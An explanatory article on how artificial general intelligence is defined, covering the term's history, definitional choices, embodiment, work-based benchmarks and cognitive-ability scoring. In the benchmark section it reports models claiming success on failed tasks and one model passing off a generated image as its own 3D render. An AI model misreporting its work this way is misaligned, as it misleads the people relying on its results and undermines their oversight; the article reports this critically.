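# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether it must act in the world

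## Where the term came from and what a definition has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, human-level ability. People who work on AI disagree about how broad the ability must be and which humans to compare it with, so they can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that no agreed definition exists, and that many of the proposed definitions come from companies whose own models influence the wording. The paper also reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. Her example was that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers, which would not be enough evidence for someone who thinks general ability includes physical tasks such as fixing a sink.

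People have long disagreed about whether AGI must perceive and act in the physical world. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Many later definitions leave out physical tasks like greasing a car.

### Origin of the term

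The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about arms races, and he discussed AGI as one of two technologies that might let a country build and run an arsenal without people. He meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He did not require consciousness or a brain-like design. Much of this work is physical, but the AI replaces the human brain and uses equipment that already exists, such as the aircraft it flies.

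Later discussions of Gubrud's definition leave out its military setting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem more about work in general than it was.

The term reached AI researchers through a book on powerful, broadly capable AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. Springer published the hardcover of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*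 in November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for nearly the same thing. Goertzel objected to that name because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude about systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He also had doubts about "artificial general intelligence", because he thought no real intelligence would ever be totally general.

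In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, theorem-proving or driving a car. By AGI they meant a software program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, with thoughts and feelings of its own. On this account, a self-driving car is narrow even though it acts in the physical world, and a general system can be software without a body. Their description also conflicts with Gubrud's by including an inner life, which his did not require.

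Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term appealed to researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative, because it implied that only some of her colleagues were doing meaningful work. Mitchell attributes the loss of physical tasks from definitions of AGI to Moravec's paradox, the pattern in which robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs while computers did well at mathematics. Definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If she is right, physical tasks were first excluded because they were hard, which is not a good enough reason to exclude them, though there may be a better one.

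### The choices a definition makes

Take the phrase "as good as a human at most tasks". Nobody can apply it to a system as it stands. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes this point about a close relative, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fuller list of what a definition has to settle would be:

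- which tasks count, and whether the system must manage most of them or all;
- the reference human, meaning the person or group that the definition compares the machine with;
- how good the system must be relative to that reference;
- how much help from people it may have;
- whether its running cost matters;
- whether physical tasks are on the list.

An invented example shows how much each of these choices matters. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, 60 that people do at a desk and 40 that need hands or legs. A system matches the median adult at 48 of the desk tasks and can do none of the others. Its builders exclude the physical tasks, allow the system occasional help, ignore its cost, and announce AGI. Each row after the first changes one of their choices and keeps the system the same.

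| Choice changed | Tasks passed | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the builders' version) | 48 of 60 (80%) | Yes |
| "Most tasks" becomes "all tasks" | 48 of 60 (80%) | No |
| The reference human does the task for a living | 24 of 60 (40%) | No |
| The system must beat 90% of adults, not half | 28 of 60 (47%) | No |
| Nobody may step in to help | 27 of 60 (45%) | No |
| It may cost no more than paying a person | 33 of 60 (55%) | Yes |
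| Physical tasks count | 48 of 100 (48%) | No |

Published definitions differ on all of these. On tasks, OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, whereas other definitions count mental abilities whether or not anyone pays for them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats "most" and "all" as separate steps on its five-step scale of generality. An agent at the fourth step operates across most human cognitive domains, and an agent at the fifth covers every domain.

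The reference human varies just as much. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual and explicitly rejects a composite with the combined knowledge of all well-educated people, a far harder standard that no actual person meets. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no such choice can make "human-level" work as a theoretical definition. It says that people differ too much in schooling, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a fixed standard, and that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. The first objection is fair against anyone who leaves the comparison group unstated, but a researcher can answer it by naming a group and testing its members. The second, which is harder to answer, counts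 against the idea that matching humans proves generality in an absolute sense. But most people who use the term probably want something more modest, a machine about as versatile as a person.

How good the system has to be depends partly on whether high scores in some areas can make up for low scores in others. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the share of a human sample that it beats on each. They consider a system that scores above the median on nine faculties but below it on the tenth to have a significant weakness, which excellent scores elsewhere do not offset. A definition could require a system to beat the median on all ten or to reach the 99th percentile on all ten, and a system could meet the first requirement while falling far short of the second.

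A definition also has to specify how much human help the system may receive. Pennachin and Goertzel include self-control in their definition of AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, define AGI mainly by performance on economically valuable work and do not require it to pursue goals independently. People can also help before the task begins. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, counts the demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments that people supply for a new task as part of what the system needs to adapt. By that measure, a robot that needs two demonstrations to learn to fold a shirt is more general than one that needs two thousand, even if both fold it equally well.

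Some definitions include cost and others don't. Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) allows for a system that is generally intelligent but too expensive for anyone to use. The survey question is about the economy and the paper is about ability, so they don't really conflict, but "AGI" in a headline could mean either.

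*A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". *From Checklists to Clusters* accepts that a system could score 95% on its cognitive measure and still be unable to find its way around a room. *Defining AI Agents* reports a middle position from a 2023 review of nine definitions, that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality. Burnell and colleagues call their framework cognitive, but the outputs it covers include motor movements as well as speech, text and computer control, so the word "cognitive" does not settle whether a definition includes physical tasks.

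### Language models, harnesses and robots

Most current claims about AGI concern systems built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. They then usually train it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems in fields like mathematics and programming where software can check the result.

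A model of this kind only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, has to turn that text into actions. The harness lists the available tools in the model's input and checks the output for a request in an agreed format. When one appears, the harness carries it out, by running a command or clicking a button, and puts the result into the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the task ends or the harness reaches a limit. An agent is a system that works this way towards a goal over many steps. For example, one asked to find unpaid invoices might request a list of files, read the list, open the likely ones, and then write its answer.

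Harnesses make it less clear whether a definition of AGI should judge the model or the whole system. One speaker at the World Science Festival described harnesses as classical AI made of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and credited them and other additions with most of the recent progress. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often do not disclose the parts and outsiders may not be able to separate them. They accept the awkward result that the same model will look more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. To partly correct for this, they would give the human sample the same tools.

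Four kinds of system come up throughout the dispute over AGI and the physical world:

- A text-only system has text for its training data, its inputs and its outputs. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was one.
- A multimodal model also takes in or produces images, sound or video.
- A software agent acts on computers through a harness. The model inside may be text-only or multimodal.
- A robot senses and moves in physical space. Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs commands for the motors.

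*Physical AI* gives an example of the last kind: the model π0.5 has carried out household tasks in homes not in its training data.

### Three meanings of "acting in the world"

People arguing about whether AGI must "act in the world" conflate perceiving the world, causing effects in it, and having a body. A model that describes photographs has no body and perceives the world only in a limited sense, and it changes nothing unless somebody acts on the description. A text-only agent that cancels a hotel booking also has no body, but it affects the traveller without seeing anything.

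Embodiment means having a body, such as a robot, through which a system senses and changes its physical surroundings. The body need not contain the part that does the thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Alan Turing, in his 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*, considered building a machine to imitate a whole person. Turing reasoned that the machine's brain might be too big to fit inside the part that moves and senses, and would have to control that part remotely. A model that runs in a data centre and controls a robot arm over a network has the same arrangement.

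Some tests of AGI require all three. In the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Other requirements are weaker than they sound. A camera feed, without an arm, might be enough to meet the objection that a system has never perceived anything. An agent that breaks a program and has to repair it already partly meets the objection that the system has never had to live with the results of its own choices.

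Most leading models of 2026 accept images as well as text, some handle sound or video, and their makers offer them inside harnesses that let them browse the web and run programs. An objection to "systems that only read and write text" therefore does not apply to most of the systems now in dispute. Critics can still object more narrowly that an uploaded picture is a poor substitute for continuous sight, that changing a file is unlike moving an object, and that very few of these models spend any time controlling a robot.

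## AGI as the ability to do human work

The main attraction of defining AGI by work is that people who disagree about what intelligence is can often agree on whether someone has done a job. For example, a client who commissions a floor plan can check its measurements against the building without having an opinion on whether the software that drew it understands rooms.

Doing a job is also a harder test than passing an exam. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Last Exam* that AI systems have mastered championship games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, while their effect on economic output has stayed surprisingly small. Under a definition based on such tests, a system could count as AGI long before it could do people's jobs. Most people outside the field care about work, since a machine able to do most jobs would change wages, taxes and the power of its owner,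 whether or not it had a mind. Governments also already keep lists of occupations with their tasks and wages, so researchers can write a test without first settling on a theory of the mind's faculties.

### The wording of the OpenAI Charter

The best-known definition of this kind is probably the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that newer principles from chief executive Sam Altman focus more on the present and less on a future AGI.

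OpenAI does not specify how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous". Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, takes the phrase to mean that the system can work without a person directing every action. Such a system could still need instructions, as employees do. On a reasonable reading, it accepts an assignment, asks about the things a competent employee would ask about, and returns finished work. A chatbot that drafts a contract while a lawyer corrects each clause would not qualify, however good the clauses were.

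OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to "outperform" humans, so read literally, it excludes a system that only matches human workers on every task. OpenAI also leaves open whether the comparison is with the average person in a job or the best, and whether price counts. Suppose an accountant produces slightly better accounts than a machine that finishes in a minute for a dollar. The Charter does not settle which outperformed the other, whereas the surveys on high-level machine intelligence require the machine to be both better and cheaper.

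"Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most tasks, most hours or most wages. These measures can give different results, because cleaners as a group work far more hours than surgeons but for much lower pay. Unpaid childcare and housework seem to fall outside the definition unless somebody assigns them a market price.

The definition also has to refer to the work people do at the time of the assessment, and it has to require some generality. In 1800 most people in most countries worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work in rich countries, but nobody considers those machines AGI. The plural "systems" weakens the generality requirement, since thousands of narrow programs could together outperform people at most jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains why that would be different from general ability. The electronic calculator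 took over the work of human calculators, but when those people retrained for other jobs, the calculator could not do the same. An AI that automated all current remote work without being tuned to those particular tasks would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs too.

The Charter does not mention bodies. Physical work counts if it is economically valuable, so whether AGI needs a robot depends on how much of the economy is physical. For example, a hypothetical system might outperform people at 80% of computer work, measured by wages, and at no other work. If "most" means more than half of all wages, the system would outperform people at most work only if computer work earned more than 62.5% of all wages.

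| Hypothetical share of wages earned by computer work | Share of all work the system can do | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% × 40% = 32% | No |
| 62.5% | 80% × 62.5% = 50% | No, by a hair |
| 70% | 80% × 70% = 56% | Yes |

In the 40% economy, perfect computer work would not be enough. The system would need slightly more than 18 further percentage points from the 60% of wages that physical work earns, so it would have to control robots that could do just over 30% of that work. The same machine would be AGI in one country but not in another, and it could stop being AGI if nurses' pay rose. This is strange if AGI is supposed to be a property of the machine, but less so if the definition is meant to mark the point at which society has to change.

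### Practical tests, and whether they need a body

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on the early mobile robot Shakey, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, which avoids having to decide how many jobs count as "most". "Acceptably" is also an easier standard than "outperform". A system without a body could earn a partial score, but it would need to have or control one to pass completely, because some paid jobs involve physical work such as mending roofs and lifting patients.

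Wozniak's coffee test requires a body, because the machine has to find the kitchen, work out which appliance makes coffee, and operate it. Making coffee need not be paid work, so the test fits only loosely with the work definitions. It is also weak because it covers a single task. A company could train a robot on ten thousand kitchens and end up with a machine that makes coffee and does nothing else. An intelligent person who cannot use their arms would fail. The test is more persuasive as a spot check on a robot that its builders did not prepare for making coffee, since a robot that could manage this in an unfamiliar kitchen could probably do other chores there.

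Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and instead described "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. This model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and engineering. It would have a remote worker's tools, including audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access, and would work unsupervised on tasks for hours, days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working many times faster than a person. Amodei specifies that it would have no body, though it could control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

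Amodei compares powerful AI with people far more able than anyone the Charter requires, yet such AI could still fail the Charter's test. If computer work accounted for only 40% of wages and the available robots were clumsy, a data centre full of AI systems as able as Nobel-level scientists would not outperform people at most economically valuable work. The systems might soon design better robots, but they would already fit Amodei's description before then.

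### How measurement narrows the work to computers

Nobody has tested an AI system on most of the work in the economy. Researchers have instead built benchmarks from tasks whose output is a file or a change to a database, and each step in building them leaves out some of the work that the definitions include.

To build *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, they chose the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had the language model GPT-4o label each task digital or non-digital. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about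 $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average.

This procedure excludes physical work in two ways. It leaves out occupations below the 60% line, and it includes those above the line without their physical part. A nursing professional quoted in the paper praised the healthcare tasks for requiring close attention to a physician's words, clinical accuracy and formatting, which is real work but doesn't involve touching a patient. Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge. They put the full context in the prompt, although in most offices working out what a manager wants is a good part of the job.

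For 220 of the tasks, experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by people, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, it reported that the model equalled or beat the professionals 70.9% of the time. It reported higher figures for some later models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's current flagship GPT-6 Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

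The Remote Labor Index came out in the same month as GDPval, and models of the same generation failed almost all of its projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include animated advertisements, 3D product models, architectural plans and browser games, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent at launch, Manus, reached 2.5%.

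Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that did not suit a standardised test, leaving 43. The final projects cover 23 categories. They excluded local photography because it requires someone to be on site, tutoring because it requires talking to a client, and project management because it requires a team. They accept that a system could score 100% on their test and still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they left out.

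By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Some of the rise comes from better harnesses, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. A client would still have rejected all three of the Fable 5 projects the Center displayed. GPT-5.5 had presented an image generator's picture as a render of its own 3D model of a bathroom.

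Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of professions. More than 250 experts contributed completed projects, and Sun and colleagues sorted the resulting 1,490 tasks into 55 fields. An agent works on a virtual machine with a screen, mouse, keyboard and command line, and a program then compares its output with a hidden reference or a rubric. The researchers excluded sectors whose core work "is not meaningfully digital". They included manufacturing, but only the work that can be done on a computer. An agent may simulate plastic flowing into a mould, but it never has to make the part. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the average full-pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%.

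*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on work across 47 simulated business applications. In a typical task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, rename the lower-priority meeting, and post a summary to the right chat channel. The agent must find out for itself which commands each application accepts. It gets no partial credit, and it fails if it emails the whole company to make sure it reaches one person. The best model in April 2026 scored 9.9%.

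OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The page does not identify the version of Agents' Last Exam or the scoring rule behind the 59.3%, which matches neither of the two figures in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 of the public tasks.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
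|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, from OpenAI | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| Version 1.1, tasks fully completed, from Snorkel AI | 42.6% | 30.3% |
| Version 1.1, average score with partial credit, from Snorkel AI | 73.1% | 48.4% |
| AutomationBench, from OpenAI | 41.4% | 18.1% |

So 59.3% doesn't mean that Astra can do 59% of professional work, or even 59% of the benchmark. An employer would probably care most about the 42.6%, because a circuit board missing some of its connections is useless. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rate of full passes on the leaderboard, at 45.9%.

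The AutomationBench figure is misleading in the other direction. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells automation software, and they modelled their tasks on workflows that had gone badly for its customers. They then made the easier tasks harder by adding decoy records and burying information. On a separate set of plain workflows, even the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. Astra's 41.4% is therefore a poor measure of how much ordinary office administration it could do, and the true share may be a good deal higher.

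They also found that the leading models of April 2026 usually reported success when they had failed a task. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%. This bears directly on whether such models are "highly autonomous", because a worker who admits failure can be left alone for much longer than one who fails and claims success.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examine GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they do not think high scores would show that AI can automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained. This seems right, and high scores would be even weaker evidence of AGI as the Charter defines it, because that definition also covers physical professions.

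### Objections to defining AGI by work

Whether a machine does a job depends on more than its intelligence. The machine may cost too much, or the law may require a licensed person to sign the prescription or the building plan. Customers may also prefer a human. Computers have played better chess than the world champion for decades, and people still pay to watch grandmasters. Employment could therefore stay high even with very capable machines, or fall because of cheap machines that each do only a few tasks.

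Defenders can reply that the Charter requires systems to outperform people, not to replace them. Patwardhan and colleagues rely on the same distinction. They note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and conclude that it is better to test ability directly than to wait for the employment figures. (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to profits instead, which depend on all of these outside factors.) The reply works, but it gives up some of the definition's appeal, which was that anyone could see a machine doing a job. The evidence is now a score on tasks that researchers selected, with most of the clients, colleagues and physical objects removed.

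Cost is harder to set aside than law or custom. The Center for AI Safety let most agents spend up to $50 on a project and raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Freelancers had done half the projects for $200 or less each. An agent that does equally good work for more money than a freelancer might impress a psychologist, but the client would still hire the freelancer.

Another objection is that, by the Charter's standard, almost no individual person has general intelligence. A good translator or surgeon, for example, cannot do most of the other jobs in the economy. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this gap between individual and collective ability when they contrast their benchmark, which measures AI against the combined skills of many specialists, with *A Definition of AGI*, which measures it against a single well-educated person.

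One solution is to treat the work test as sufficient but not necessary for AGI. A single system that outperformed people at most jobs would surely be general, but a system that failed the test might be general too, just as people are even though no one person could pass it. This position is sensible, but it means that nobody can use the Charter to show that AGI has not arrived.

Nilsson had a better answer, which was to build machines that people could educate for any of the thousands of jobs humans do, instead of a special-purpose system for each. An ordinary person can't do most jobs today but could learn many of them, one at a time, with months or years of training. To test a system for this ability, evaluators would choose a job it had never done, give it roughly the training a new employee gets, and see whether it became competent. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam and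 AutomationBench all test what a system can do before any such training.

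## AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities

People use the same memory, attention and reasoning in many different jobs, and some definitions of AGI measure those abilities directly. This avoids the problem that no single person can do most jobs, because an ordinary adult has nearly all of the abilities measured. But somebody has to decide which abilities to include and how to combine the scores.

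### Levels instead of a finish line

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a Google DeepMind team, proposed grading systems instead of asking whether they are AGI. It rated them on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and on generality, the range of tasks on which they reach that standard. The team modelled the scheme on the levels used for self-driving cars.

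*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists five levels of AI performance. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The Go program AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow system, and the protein-structure program AlphaFold is a superhuman narrow system, while chatbots such as ChatGPT were only emerging AGI. To count as competent AGI, a system would have to match the median skilled adult at most tasks.

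The word "skilled" makes these thresholds much harder to meet. Most adults speak no Finnish, so a system with a phrase book could translate it better than the median adult. With "skilled" included, the system is compared with the median adult among those who can translate Finnish.

Morris and colleagues rated autonomy separately, so a system can reach a high level while people still direct its work. Such a system would not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues also did not require physical tasks. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought a choice between "narrow" and "general" too crude and proposed five degrees of generality. A bigger practical difficulty is that nobody can apply the phrase "most tasks" without a list of tasks.

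### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at one puzzle about unfamiliar patterns tend to be good at others. The theory groups more than 80 narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with general intelligence at the top. Kevin McGrew, who combined two earlier theories into this one, is a co-author of the AGI paper.

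Hendrycks and his co-authors use ten broad abilities, worth 10 percentage points each. A score of 100% would mean AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
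| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
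| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a picture | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The totals are less precise than they look. The paper gives descriptions and examples of tasks rather than a fixed test, and evaluators grade systems by hand with whatever tests are available, so two evaluators could reasonably reach different totals. The human standard is also an estimate. A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a much higher standard than having a degree. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, criticise earlier efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

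Their own framework, from March 2026, draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as mental testing. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it.

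Under this framework, AI systems would do the same tasks as a sample of adults with a secondary education. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on the answers, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Each system would receive a profile of ten percentiles, with no pass mark. Morris also co-authored this framework, but its comparison group is easier to beat than the "skilled adults" of the 2023 levels, since most people in the sample would have no training in fields such as law or programming.

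### Leaving out the body

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory covers bodily abilities. McGrew's list of broad abilities has 16 entries, including touch, smell, kinesthetic ability (sensing one's own movement), and the skill and speed of movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another generality score based on the theory that includes a sensory and motor domain. So the decision to exclude the body came from Hendrycks and his co-authors, who wanted to measure the mind rather than its actuators and sensors.

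They do not apply that reason consistently. Eyes and ears are sensors too, yet sight and hearing make up 20% of the score, while touch is not scored. GPT-4 got zero for both sight and hearing because it could not take in images or sound.

A text-only system cannot be AGI under this definition, however well it reasons. It would lose all 20 points for sight and hearing and nearly all of the 8 points for holding sounds and images in working memory. It could score no higher than the low 70s, and the limit is probably lower because some of the speed tests also use pictures or sound.

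The argument about actuators also justifies excluding motors better than it justifies excluding motor skill. Suppose a robot arm keeps dropping a shirt. If a person steering the same arm remotely could fold the shirt, the fault would be in the system that normally controls the arm, and that system is part of what the definition is supposed to measure.

The test still covers some knowledge of the physical world. In one task, the system sees a picture of a suitcase and has to identify the path the zipper should follow to close it. In another, it has to judge whether the events in a video are physically plausible. The test also includes a one-point movement task, in which the system has to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

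Adding touch and bodily movement to the list would lower GPT-5's result from 57% to 47.5%, if both had the same weight as the other abilities and GPT-5 scored zero on them. Its ten existing scores, each out of 100, add up to 570, and that total would be divided by 12 instead of 10. A system with perfect scores on the original ten abilities would get 83%, and it would need a body to score higher.

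Gary Marcus, a critic of language models and a co-author of the paper, had earlier proposed a test that included a physical task. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recounts that in 2022 he suggested requiring one system to succeed at three or more of five tasks, including Wozniak's coffee test. A system could pass without making coffee, so his test did not require a body either.

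Burnell and colleagues classify control of "a body or robotic actuators" under generation, alongside speech and writing. They mean the ability to carry out an action, as distinct from deciding which action to take. They do not work out how to test touch, smell or the sense of temperature. They write that these senses would help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing, but that it is unclear how much the senses matter for intelligence.

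The framework lists motor control as part of generation but does not make it a requirement, because generation gets only one overall score. According to the framework, the simplest way to calculate that score is to combine the results of all the tasks in the faculty. A system with no body might then beat most people on generation because it writes and speaks so well. If half the tasks involved handling objects, the same system would probably fall below the median. In practice, the people who choose the tasks will therefore decide whether the framework requires a body.

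### Adding up the scores

GPT-5's total of 57% does not necessarily mean that it is more than halfway to AGI, because the total is a simple sum in which full marks in mathematics offset the zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that this could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has a form of amnesia because it cannot store any new memories.

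Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and that the calculation should penalise gaps. One way is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean is also zero. Raising that score to 30 out of 100 would increase the ordinary average by only three points, to 60%, but would raise the geometric mean from zero to 54%.

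Fourati did not want to choose a single kind of average, so he used a family of them. If *s* stands for the ability scores and there are *n* abilities, the formula is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and when *p* is −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's final measure averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the sum of its published scores.

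| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

The 16% in the geometric row should strictly be zero, but Fourati replaced zero scores with one millionth to avoid this. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. The result depends heavily on this technical setting, even though no test could distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of one hundredth.

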